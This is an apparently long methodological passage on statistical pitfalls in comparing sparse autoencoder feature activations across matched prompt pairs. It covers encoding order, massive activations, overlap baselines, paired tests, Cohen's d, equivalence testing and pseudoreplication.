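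Averaging over tokens also gives less weight to long prompts when the effect is local. The same 24 units add 0.6 to the average in a 40-token prompt but 0.06 in a 400-token prompt. If prompts vary that much in length, the short ones will dominate the mean difference. Restricting the score to a fixed number of tokens after the change avoids this.

Scores that only record whether a feature is active need a cut-off, and the natural one, zero, treats an activation of 0.1 the same as one of 50. To find features specific to a category of text, the LessWrong author instead counted a text only if the feature's activation reached 5.0. The author calls this value somewhat arbitrary but doubts that it matters much, since it is the same for every feature. However, features differ in their typical range, so one that never exceeds 4 could separate two categories perfectly and still never be counted.

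The raw values, before the SAE's rule sets some to zero, can show why a feature switched off. Among the lost features that had been active at earlier layers, Bolik and colleagues found that around 80% had a raw value near zero on the noun, and few had a strongly negative one. For JumpReLU SAEs, "near zero" meant no further from zero than the feature's own threshold. The added adjective had therefore mostly left these features without enough input to activate, rather than pushing them strongly in the opposite direction, as "the feature was suppressed" might suggest.

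### Encoding before or after averaging

A researcher who wants a mean can encode every token and average the feature activations, or average the model's vectors and encode the result once. The second method is faster but computes a different quantity.

Suppose a feature has raw values of +2 and −2 on two tokens before the ReLU is applied. The encoder is linear up to that point, so averaging the two tokens' vectors before encoding gives a raw value of 0 and an activation of 0, even though the feature is active on the first token. Encoding each token first gives activations of 2 and 0, which average to 1.

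With ReLU, the average of the encodings is never smaller than the encoding of the average, because ReLU is convex (it only bends upwards). With JumpReLU, the average of the encodings can be smaller or larger. For example, if the threshold is 4 and the raw values are 5 and 3.5, the activations are 5 and 0, which average 2.5. The raw values average 4.25, which is above the threshold, so encoding their average gives 4.25.

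With TopK, averaging activations before encoding also reduces the number of features that can be active. If K = 64, an averaged vector can activate at most 64 features, however long the text, while encoding 40 tokens separately can activate up to 2,560. A feature that is strong on only one token will usually not be among the averaged vector's 64.

Bolik and colleagues used each order for a different purpose. They averaged the vectors of a word's tokens to measure the similarity of the model's own states, but encoded each token and then combined the results to find active features. Encoding first is the better default for a claim about SAE features, since SAEs normally learn from single-token vectors and an average of 40 such vectors may not resemble any of them. Averaging first makes sense if the claim is about the model's average state and the SAE is only used to describe it.

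### Massive activations and the first token

Some tokens, often the first in a text, have vectors many times longer than the others because a few entries are extremely large. These massive activations can be nearly independent of the text's content, and they attract attention from later tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten language models to study their effects.

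The main consequence is that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of these models lay along the first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. An SAE can reconstruct a vector along one direction in many ways. A vector of length 10 could come from one feature that points the same way and has an activation of 10, or from two features at angles of 60 degrees on either side, each with an activation of 10. Each of the two contributes 5 in the right direction, and their sideways parts, about 8.7 each, cancel. Training a TopK SAE does not favor the single feature as long as both solutions fit within the limit of K active features, so different training runs produce different sets of features.

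Delisle and Tan ranked features by ablation damage. They removed one feature at a time from the SAE's output, replaced the model's state with that output, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They counted a top feature as matched if an SAE from another training run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Across the five most affected models, the average number without a match was between 43.5 and 48. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where the first principal component has a smaller share of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had a match.

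A matched-pair study ranks features by how much their activations differ, so these figures don't predict how many of its top features would reappear in another SAE. In the two-feature example, removing one feature does so much damage because nothing then cancels the other's sideways part. Comparing activations leaves both features in place, so it doesn't disturb this cancellation. Even the high figures for Gemma 2 depend on the ranking. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by activation multiplied by its estimated effect on the model's error, the share with a match fell to 45.5% in the 2B model and 16% in the 9B model.

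Features can still have very large activations on these tokens. If an SAE's directions have length 1 and it reproduces a vector exactly, ignoring the constant bias, its activations must add up to at least the vector's length. Suppose each prompt has 40 tokens, and a feature has an activation of 400 on the first token of both prompts. On one later token, its activation is 4 in condition A and 0 in condition B.

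| Score | Condition A | Condition B | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all tokens | 10.1 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Maximum, all tokens | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Mean, without the first token | 0.103 | 0 | 0.103 |
| Maximum, without the first token | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both prompts begin with the same token, so the feature's activation on that token cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. The maximum is the same for both prompts, so it doesn't show the change. A ratio of the two means would barely show it, since 10.1 is only 1% more than 10.0. In a list of the most active features, this feature would rank near the top for both prompts because of a token that is irrelevant to the comparison.

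One result suggests that means are fairly robust. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topic or emotion from the mean activations of 20 features, using either ordinary SAEs or SAEs trained after removing the first principal component. Averaged over four tasks, the accuracy of the two versions differed by less than one percentage point in every model, though the gap reached about three points on single tasks.

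Leaving out the first token is the obvious remedy, but it works only in some models. The table gives the first principal component's share of the variance in texts of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

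By default, Llama's tokenizer puts a special start token before every text, and the massive activations occur mostly at that token. If the researcher turns the token off, leaving out the first position hardly helps. In Qwen-2.5-7B, leaving out the first position hardly helps even with the default settings. These percentages describe the model's vectors, so they do not measure how stable or meaningful the SAE's features are.

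A more general check is to measure the length of every token's vector and leave out the extreme ones. Delisle and Tan tried this with the public Qwen-Scope SAEs, whose developers had removed such vectors from the training data. With all tokens included, the reconstruction error of one layer 7 SAE was slightly larger than the variance, so always guessing the average vector would have been more accurate. Leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with vectors more than five times the median length reduced the error to 24% of the variance. Feature activations on the excluded tokens are therefore hard to trust. For the same reason, prompt scores from Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope should leave out start, end and padding tokens (filler that makes prompts equally long), which were also left out when those SAEs were trained.

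The researcher can leave out features instead of tokens. Delisle and Tan excluded features whose direction had a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01 with the first principal component. This removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 by ablation damage had a match in another run. Choosing another layer may also help, although the claim would then be about that layer's features. In Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component accounted for 93% of the variance at layer 12 but 11% at the final layer, where 96% of the top 50 already had a match.

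The problem also affects the choice of SAE, since researchers often choose by variance explained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's ordinary SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first principal component. Most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another lies outside that component.

### Lists of top-ranked features

If a feature is outside a saved top-ten list, its activation could be anything from zero up to the tenth value on the list. Suppose feature F has an activation of 2.4 on a token in condition A. In condition B, F is not on the list and the tenth value is 2.0, so the difference is between 0.4 and 2.4. Treating the missing activation as zero always produces the largest possible difference. The safest solution is to encode the prompts again and save all non-zero activations. If that is impossible, the researcher can calculate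 the result with both ends of the range.

TopK SAEs have a similar cut built in, so even a complete record of activations can be misleading. Suppose K = 2 and three features have raw values of 5, 4 and 3 in condition B, so only the first two are active. In condition A, a fourth feature rises to 4.5 and takes second place. The second feature's activation is now zero, although its raw value is still 4. Supporting a claim that a feature "switches off" under TopK therefore requires the feature's raw values.

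#### How much overlap is a lot?

Researchers also compare whole lists to see whether two texts activate the same features. The simplest measure, overlap, is the number of shared features divided by the length of one list. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. For the lists {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {2, 6, 7, 8, 9}, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%, and the Jaccard similarity is 1/9, or about 11%.

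Either number needs a baseline. If two lists each contain $k$ features drawn at random from $N$, each feature on the first list has a probability of $k/N$ of being on the second. The lists therefore share

$$k \times \frac{k}{N} = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

features on average. Two random lists of 20 from an SAE with 24,576 features share 0.016 features, or 0.08% of their length.

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* reports much larger overlaps. For each form of a topic, such as mathematics in symbols or in words, the author listed the 20 features with the highest mean activation. Lists for different forms of the same topic overlapped by 18.9% (about 4 of 20 features) in GPT-2 Small and 60.3% (about 12 of 20) in Gemma 2 9B.

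The higher overlap in Gemma 2 9B doesn't by itself show that the larger model represents the same idea more consistently across forms. The author attributes it to density, since about 7% to 38% of the SAE's features were active in a typical text, compared with about 1% in GPT-2 Small. Density alone doesn't fully explain the overlap, because both lists stop at 20 features and a larger pool of candidates reduces chance overlap. A simpler possibility is that Gemma's SAEs have more features that are strongly active in nearly every text. If the same 12 features appeared in every top-20 list, any two texts would overlap by at least 60%, whatever their topics. Features driven by a shared first token could have this effect if the means include that token.

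The random baseline can't detect this because it treats all features as equally likely to appear. Comparing lists from different topics is a better baseline, and the post does so for another measure, the cosine similarity of the full sets of activations:

| Model | Same topic, different form | Different topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.503 | 0.137 | 0.366 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.825 | 0.695 | 0.130 |

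Gemma has higher similarity within topics, but its similarity between unrelated topics is also high, and the gap between the two is only about a third as large as in GPT-2 Small. (Elsewhere the post gives 0.93 and 0.80 for Gemma, which leaves the gap unchanged.) Comparing against unrelated topics could also change how the overlaps of 18.9% and 60.3% should be read, so they do not show which model responds more to meaning.

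The opposite mistake is to compare an overlap only with its maximum. The author also listed the five most specific features for each form, those active mainly on that form and not on other topics. The average Jaccard similarity between forms of the same topic was 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma 2 9B. Because these values are far below 1, the author concludes that the features mostly detect the form of a text. However, a Jaccard similarity of 0.151 between two lists of five corresponds to about 1.3 shared features, whereas random lists would share 0.001 on average. About a third of the comparisons found no shared features, so form clearly matters, but some of the most specific features seem to follow the topic.

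Shuffling is a suitable baseline for matched pairs. The researcher calculates the average overlap between the two prompts in each pair, then matches each condition A prompt with the condition B prompt from another pair and recalculates the average. Features that are active in almost every prompt raise both averages equally, so any excess in the real pairs comes from what the two prompts in a pair have in common, which in the running example is mainly the request.

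## Mean differences, pair-level effects and the tests for each

With one score per prompt, each feature has one difference per matched pair. The researcher has to decide which property of these differences to make a claim about, and whether there are enough pairs to support that claim. The second decision is not straightforward, because a language model's activations on a given prompt are not random.

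### Where chance comes in

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) states that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Generated text varies because the software samples each token from the probabilities the model computes. Reading SAE activations on a fixed prompt involves no sampling. If F's score in one pair is 0.5 higher in condition A, it will be 0.5 higher every time the researcher runs that pair, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The researcher therefore needs no statistical test to establish the mean difference over the tested pairs.

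But a claim that F responds to mentions of a test also covers requests and wordings that the researcher didn't try. The 200 pairs are only a sample, and another 200 would have had a different mean. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark questions similarly, as draws from a much larger, unseen population. It divides the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from random variation in the model's answers to each question. The second part disappears if the benchmark uses the probability of the correct answer instead of a sampled answer. SAE scores on fixed prompts also lack this second part, so all their uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

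That uncertainty can be large. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the second is not reliably better. When a model answers half of all possible questions correctly, its number of correct answers in a random set of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of two could easily come from the choice of questions.

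Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found the same kind of variation inside a model. They replaced one component's activation with its activation on an altered prompt and measured how much the output changed, which gives the exact effect for that prompt and alteration. In GPT-2 Small, these effects varied widely between prompts of the same type, so a component's average importance depended on which prompts were in the dataset.

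A score that covers the model's response has both kinds of variation, because the response is random. Averaging the score over several responses to each prompt reduces the random part. Setting the sampling temperature to zero removes the random part by making the model always pick the most probable token, but Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under study.

Sometimes the tested prompts are the whole population. Wang's example is a driving test with a published list of questions. Similarly, a company that wants to know how one change to its system prompt affects F on a fixed list of 50 requests can run all 50 and report the result without a statistical test.

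### The argument against testing

Some scientists who work with computer simulations reject significance tests, and their argument might seem to apply to language models too. White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2013), in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, give two reasons:

1. The p-value depends on the number of runs. Since runs are cheap, a researcher can make any difference significant.
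2. The programmer gave the simulations different settings, so the null hypothesis of no difference is false from the start.

One of their examples is a reef simulation with three versions of how lobsters hunt. With about 24,000 runs, the p-value was below $10^{-15}$, but the modellers concluded from the results that the choice of version made little difference.

Both reasons apply to some extent to SAE features. Merin's probes suggest that almost any edit leaves a trace in the model's later states, so if a feature is often active, a mean difference of exactly zero would be a coincidence. Large samples are also easy to get when a language model can write thousands of pairs. A very small p-value therefore doesn't show that a difference is large enough to matter.

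However, running the same prompt again does not produce a new observation, unlike rerunning a simulation with new random inputs. Copying the 200 pairs ten times would make the p-value tiny without adding information. The researcher still has to find out whether 200 different pairs are enough to determine the direction of the average effect, let alone its size. The null hypothesis can also be exactly true, since many features never activate on either prompt.

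White and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the difference instead of a p-value. For matched pairs, the researcher should report it with a confidence interval, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of pairs.

*When is Enough Enough?* (Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman, 2026) proposes instead adding runs until the variance divided by the mean stops changing. This works poorly for pair differences because the ratio is unstable when the mean is close to zero, and a stable variance doesn't guarantee a precise mean. For example, F's standard deviation might settle at 3.0 after 100 pairs, but the standard error would still be 0.3, half the size of the effect. The paper's advice on paired data does apply here, which is to use the variance of the differences rather than the variance of the scores in each condition.

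### What the claim is about

Suppose one feature rises by 0.75 in condition A in each of eight pairs, while another rises by 6 in one pair and does not change in the other seven. Both have a mean difference of 0.75, so both are more active on average in condition A, but only the first is more active in most pairs.

A third feature, G, has the same mean and a less extreme pattern. The rest of this section uses it to compare the tests:

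| Pair | Score in A | Score in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |

A claim about G could concern any of five quantities:

- **Mean difference:** 0.75.
- **Median difference:** 0.25, halfway between the fourth and fifth differences in order of size.
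- **Share of pairs that rise:** five of eight, or 62.5%. The other three don't change.
- **Change in how often the feature fires** (has a score above zero): from two of eight prompts in condition B to five of eight in condition A, an increase of 37.5 percentage points.
- **Change in strength when it fires:** from an average of 1.05 over the two active B prompts to 1.62 over the five active A prompts.

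The mean and standard deviation don't determine the other quantities. In the running example, F has a mean difference of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 3.0 across 200 pairs. If the differences follow a normal distribution, F rises in about 116 pairs. But F could also rise by 15 in eight pairs and stay the same in the other 192, which would give the same mean and almost the same standard deviation. In the second case, the researcher should read those eight pairs before claiming anything about tests in general, because they might all mention an exam.

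The mean difference suits a claim about total or average activation. For a claim about what usually happens, the share of pairs in which activation rises is a better fit, and it should appear with the shares in which activation falls or stays the same. The median difference is often uninformative for sparse features, because it is zero whenever fewer than half the pairs rise and fewer than half fall. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists a mismatch between the measured quantity and the claim among the main ways interpretability research goes wrong. Testing the mean and then writing that F "rises when the prompt mentions a test" is a small example of this mismatch.

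Researchers can also compare whole distributions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how distinct a neuron's activations are for different concepts. This distance can detect differences that a comparison of means would miss, but it doesn't show which condition has higher activations. It also doesn't use the pairing between prompts, so it can't support a claim about pairs.

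### Six methods on the same eight pairs

The usual methods for paired data are old, and even *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models item by item, contains only routines that have existed for decades. The table gives each method's result for G. All the methods assume that the pairs are independent, an assumption the next section examines.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Other assumptions | Pairs with no change | Result for G |
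|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The mean difference is zero | The sample mean is roughly normal | Count like any other pair | p ≈ 0.18 |
| Sign test | Rises and falls are equally common | None | Drop out | p = 0.0625 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | The differences are symmetric around zero | None for the null; a symmetric shape for a claim about the median | Usually drop out | p = 0.0625 |
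| Sign-flip permutation test | The differences are symmetric around zero | None for the null; a symmetric shape for a claim about the mean | Stay in, but have no effect on the p-value | p = 0.0625 |
| McNemar's test | The feature fires equally often in A and B | None | Drop out | p = 0.25 |
| Bootstrap | None (it gives an interval) | The sample resembles the population | Count like any other pair | Mean of about 0.1 to 1.8 |

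#### The t-test

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error. G's differences have a standard deviation of 1.42, so

$$t = \frac{0.75}{1.42/\sqrt{8}} \approx 1.49$$

With eight pairs, this gives a p-value of about 0.18 and a 95% interval from −0.44 to 1.94.

Pair 8 contributes most of the mean and variance. If its difference were 1.0 instead of 4.2, the mean would fall to 0.35, but t would rise to 2.57 and p would be about 0.04. If its difference were 42, t would fall to 1.05. A larger effect in one pair can therefore weaken the evidence for a mean difference. This is reasonable because another sample might not contain a pair that contributes so much of the average.

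#### The sign, Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests

The sign test uses only the directions of the changes. G rises in all five pairs that change. Under the null hypothesis, rises and falls are equally likely, so the probability of five rises is 1 in 32. Counting the equally extreme case of five falls gives p = 2/32 = 0.0625.

The Wilcoxon test ranks the non-zero differences by absolute size, from 1 for 0.2 to 5 for 4.2, and adds up the ranks of the rises, which gives 15, the maximum. The sign-flip test uses the actual sizes instead of ranks. It reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For both tests, only the all-positive and all-negative combinations are as extreme as the data, so p is again 2/32.

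With five non-zero pairs, none of these tests can produce a p-value below 0.0625, however large the differences are. A sixth rise would reduce the p-value to 2/64, or about 0.03. Some software replaces the exact Wilcoxon calculation with a normal approximation when the data contain zeros. For G, the approximation without a continuity correction gives p = 0.043, which looks significant even though the exact test cannot go that low.

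The three tests give different results when some pairs rise and others fall. If a ninth pair falls by 3.0, the p-values are 0.22 for the sign test, 0.31 for the Wilcoxon test and 0.53 for the sign-flip test. The sign test counts the fall as one of six changes, the Wilcoxon test gives it the second-largest rank, and the sign-flip test uses its full size.

The null hypothesis for the sign-flip test has to be that rises and falls in G of each size are equally common in the population of pairs. Because the model is deterministic, a single non-zero difference disproves the stronger hypothesis that the edit never affects G. In a medical trial, a coin toss decides which patient in a pair gets the drug, so swapping the labels makes no difference if the drug does nothing. That reasoning does not apply to matched prompts, because the text itself determines the condition.

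With 200 non-zero pairs, there are too many sign combinations to check them all, so the software draws a random sample of B. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/(B+1), as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes for tests of this type. Twenty draws can give a p-value below 0.05, but a study that tests thousands of features needs many more because its significance threshold is much stricter.

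None of these tests directly supports the claim that G rises in most pairs. The sign test ignores the three pairs with no change, so its result would be the same if there were 3,000 of them. The claim should be judged by the share of all pairs in which G rises. Here that is five out of eight, with an exact 95% interval from about 24% to 91%, so the data are compatible with G rising in only a quarter of all pairs.

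#### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares how often a feature fires in each condition. Pairs in which G fires on both prompts or on neither don't affect the comparison. G fires only in condition A in three pairs and only in condition B in none, so the two-sided p-value is twice the probability of three heads in three fair coin tosses, or 0.25. The coin-toss calculation for Tripathy and Buckmann's 22 unequal loan decisions was also an exact McNemar test.

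#### The bootstrap

For matched prompts, the bootstrap has to resample whole pairs, because resampling A and B prompts separately would lose the benefit of matching. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean over many questions, where the standard error formula works well. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities whose standard error has no convenient formula, such as a median or a ratio of means.

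For G, the middle 95% of bootstrap means runs from about 0.1 to 1.8. This interval excludes zero, unlike the one from the t-test, and makes the evidence look stronger than it is. G doesn't fall in any of the eight pairs, so no bootstrap sample can have a negative mean. About a third of the samples also leave out pair 8, so the result depends heavily on one observation.

Larger samples can have the same problem if large changes are rare. Suppose a feature rises by about 0.1 in 99% of all pairs and falls by 9.9 in the remaining 1%, so that the true mean difference is zero. About 60% of samples of 50 pairs would contain no falls. In those samples, both the t-test and the bootstrap would indicate a clear increase in the mean. The sign test would also be significant, but it would correctly indicate that rises are more common than falls.

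### Features that rarely fire

For most SAE features, almost all the pair differences are zero. If only one of $n$ pairs changes, t is exactly 1 and the paired version of Cohen's d is $1/\sqrt{n}$, whether the change is 0.6 or 600. The number of non-zero differences is therefore at least as important as the total number of pairs, and researchers should report both.

A two-part analysis separates how often a feature fires from how strongly it fires. As with averages over tokens, the average over prompts is the product of the two:

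$$\text{mean score} = \text{share of prompts on which it fires} \times \text{mean score when it fires}$$

G's mean activation is its firing rate times its mean activation when it fires, which is 0.625 × 1.62 ≈ 1.01 in condition A and 0.25 × 1.05 ≈ 0.26 in condition B. McNemar's test compares the firing rates. The mean activations when G fires are harder to compare, because G does not fire on the same set of prompts in both conditions.

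Averaging a feature's activation only over the prompts where it fires can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose the SAE uses ReLU and an edit adds 1 to a feature's raw value on every prompt. On three prompts, the raw values are −0.9, −0.8 and 3 before the edit and 0.1, 0.2 and 4 after it. The average activation when the feature fires drops from 3 to 1.43 because the edit makes the feature fire weakly on two more prompts.

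Restricting the second part to pairs in which the feature fires on both prompts avoids comparing different requests. For G, this leaves pairs 4 and 5, with a mean difference of 0.25 rather than the 0.57 from the averages above. But the restriction can hide effects. Suppose a feature's activation is 1.5 on every B prompt, and the edit raises it to 2.5 in half of the pairs and switches it off in the other half. The activation rises by 1 in every remaining pair, but the mean difference over all pairs is −0.25.

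Keeping only the pairs in which the feature fires in condition A is worse, because it creates a difference where none exists. Suppose a feature fires at random on 10% of prompts in either condition, always with an activation of 2. In the pairs where it fires in A, its average activation is 2 in A and 0.2 in B. The apparent effect of 1.8 comes entirely from the selection. This can happen by accident when a study saves only non-zero activations. If the researcher starts from the saved rows for A and looks up the matching rows for B, the pairs in which the feature fired only in B are lost.

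A safer approach is to divide the mean difference by type of pair. G's total increase is 6.0. Pairs 4 and 5, in which it fires on both prompts, contribute 0.5, and the three pairs in which it switches on contribute 5.5. About 92% of the increase therefore comes from G firing on more prompts. With so few pairs, this describes only the sample, and a claim about the population would need an interval for each part.

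### What pairing gains

Two prompts in a pair usually make the same request, so their scores tend to be high or low together. Subtracting one from the other removes this shared variation. The variance of a pair difference is

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances in the two conditions and $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired scores. If both variances are $\sigma^2$ and the correlation is 0.8, the variance of a difference is $0.4\sigma^2$. With unrelated prompts in the two conditions, the last term is zero and the variance is $2\sigma^2$, which is five times as large. An unpaired study would therefore need five times as many prompts in each condition for the same precision.

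In the running example, if the correlation were 0.8, F's scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.7 within each condition. The paired interval for the mean difference was 0.18 to 1.02. An unpaired analysis of the same 400 prompts would widen the interval to about −0.33 to 1.53 and raise p from 0.005 to about 0.2.

With equal variances, pairing reduces the variance by the fraction $\rho$. (In a worked example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half.) Wang shows that on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models with about 50% accuracy requires a difference of 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05. A paired comparison requires 8 points, or 2 to 4 points if it also averages over repeated answers. SAE scores on fixed prompts have no variation between repeated answers to average out.

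For sparse features, pairing may improve precision less than expected. G's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of only 0.13, mainly because G doesn't fire in B for the pair with its largest score in A. Its standard error is therefore 0.50 paired, compared with 0.52 unpaired. Pairing is still useful because it ensures that both conditions contain the same requests.

Ma and colleagues made the altered texts in their insertion experiment by adding a few tokens to copies of the unaltered ones, but they compared the two sets with t-tests for independent samples, which ignore the pairing. If a text and its copy have positively correlated scores, these tests overestimate the standard error, and the p-values are too large. This probably affected few of their results, since the classification depended almost entirely on Cohen's d.

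### How large is the effect?

*Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022) discusses reporting an effect size, such as the mean difference, in addition to statistical significance. A result from *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* shows why both are useful. With Gemma 2 9B, the SAE-based method beat the model's ordinary internal states on every task, with p < 0.004 each time, but the gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.45 on measures that run from 0 to 1. The p-values alone would not show how much the gains differed in size.

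The raw mean difference is the easiest effect size to interpret for one feature. It is less suitable for comparing features, because it favours those with large activations. One solution is to give the difference as a percentage of the feature's typical activation on text where it clearly fires. Another is Cohen's d, which has two common versions for paired data:

$$d_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\bar d}{s_d} \qquad d_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{(s_A^2+s_B^2)/2}}$$

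Here $\bar d$ is the mean difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the pair differences, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the scores in each condition. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are equal, the ratio between the two versions depends only on the correlation:

| Correlation between paired scores | Paired d divided by pooled d |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.58 |
| 0.95 | 3.16 |

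The paired d measures how consistent the change is from pair to pair, while the pooled d measures how large it is compared with the ordinary variation between prompts. The pooled d is more relevant for a researcher who wants to use F to detect tests, because a detector scores one prompt at a time, without a matched prompt. F, whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 within pairs, has a paired d of 0.2 but a pooled d of only 0.13. For G, whose scores are almost uncorrelated, the pooled d is larger, at 0.71 compared with a paired d of 0.53.

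The usual labels for Cohen's d (0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium, 0.8 for large) can therefore mislead unless the study states which version of d it used. Ma and colleagues used the pooled version and classified a feature as context-dependent if d was below 0.2. If the correlation between each text and its altered copy were 0.98, a pooled d of 0.1 would correspond to a paired d of 0.5. If the changes were also roughly normally distributed, the feature's activation would rise in about 69% of texts, yet the feature would count as unaffected by the inserted tokens.

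### Claims of no difference

Researchers often want to show that a feature does not respond to something, such as a placebo edit. A p-value above 0.05 does not show this, because the study may have been too small to detect an effect. Ma and colleagues classify any result with p ≥ 0.05 as a negligible effect. With 500 texts per group, this is nearly right, because a non-significant d must be below about 0.12, and its 95% interval cannot extend beyond about 0.25. With 20 texts per group, a d of 0.6 would count as negligible under the same rule, since its p-value is about 0.065.

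An equivalence test checks for evidence that a mean difference is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses $\Delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true mean difference is at least $\Delta$ in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the mean difference is above $-\Delta$ and below $+\Delta$, and both must be significant to reject the null. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the mean difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

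In the earlier example with 200 placebo pairs, F had a mean difference of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2.0. The 95% interval, from −0.08 to 0.48, included zero. Suppose the researcher had decided in advance that a change of less than 0.3 would not matter. The 90% interval, from −0.03 to 0.43, extends past 0.3, so the data show neither that F responds to the placebo edit nor that its response is negligible. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the researcher would need about 1,100 pairs to establish equivalence. With that many pairs, the ordinary t-test would also be significant, and the researcher would correctly conclude that F responds to the placebo edit, but too weakly to matter.

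The researcher should choose $\Delta$ before seeing the results, because it largely determines the outcome. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts its equivalence tests from an earlier method that fixed its limits in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference can appear when nothing has changed. For SAE activations on fixed prompts, this difference would always be zero, because both runs would be identical. Placebo pairs are the closest substitute, and the changes they produce can help set $\Delta$ if the pairs come from a separate pilot study.

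The mean difference can be equivalent to zero even when F changes in individual pairs. A placebo edit that raises F by 5 in half of the pairs and lowers it by 5 in the other half has a mean effect of zero. To claim that F rarely changes, the researcher should report the share of pairs whose absolute difference is below $\Delta$, with a confidence interval.

Similar caution applies to features that show no change in any pair. If F has a difference of zero in all 200 pairs, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the share of pairs in which it changes is about 1.5%. This result does not limit the mean difference, because F could change by a large amount in those few pairs. If F rose by 60 in 1% of all pairs and stayed the same in the rest, its mean difference would be 0.6, the same as in the running example. About 13% of samples of 200 pairs would contain no pair in which F changed.

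## Tokens, prompts and templates that are not independent

The tests in the previous section assume that the pairs are independent, meaning that one pair's difference does not help predict another's. Pairs made from the same template often break this assumption. If F rises for one request that follows "This request comes from a test", it will probably also rise for another request that follows the same sentence. Tokens from one prompt are usually even more alike, because they share a topic, wording and much of the model's earlier computation.

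Pseudoreplication is counting such related measurements as independent observations. For example, a researcher who records F on 20 tokens in each of 200 prompts has 4,000 activations. A t-test on all 4,000 usually underestimates the standard error, because the researcher sampled 200 prompts, not 4,000 separate tokens.

### What a grouped sample is worth

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the members of a group are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

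$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the groups' true averages and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance within groups. (In the previous section, $\rho$ stood for the correlation between the two scores of a pair.) If $\rho$ is 0, two tokens from the same prompt are no more alike than two tokens from different prompts. If $\rho$ is 1, every token in a prompt has the same activation, and one token per prompt is enough.

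With groups of $m$ observations each, the variance of the overall mean is larger than it would be for independent observations. The factor is the design effect:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

The 1 stands for an observation's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlation with the $m - 1$ others in its group. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

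With 20 tokens per prompt and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$, so the 4,000 tokens give about as much precision as 597 independent tokens. This is more than the number of prompts because an average over 20 tokens is more precise than a single token. If half of the prompts belong to each condition and F does not differ between them, a nominal 5% test that treats the tokens as independent will give a false positive about 45% of the time. A test on the 200 prompt means accounts for the correlation within prompts without an estimate of $\rho$.

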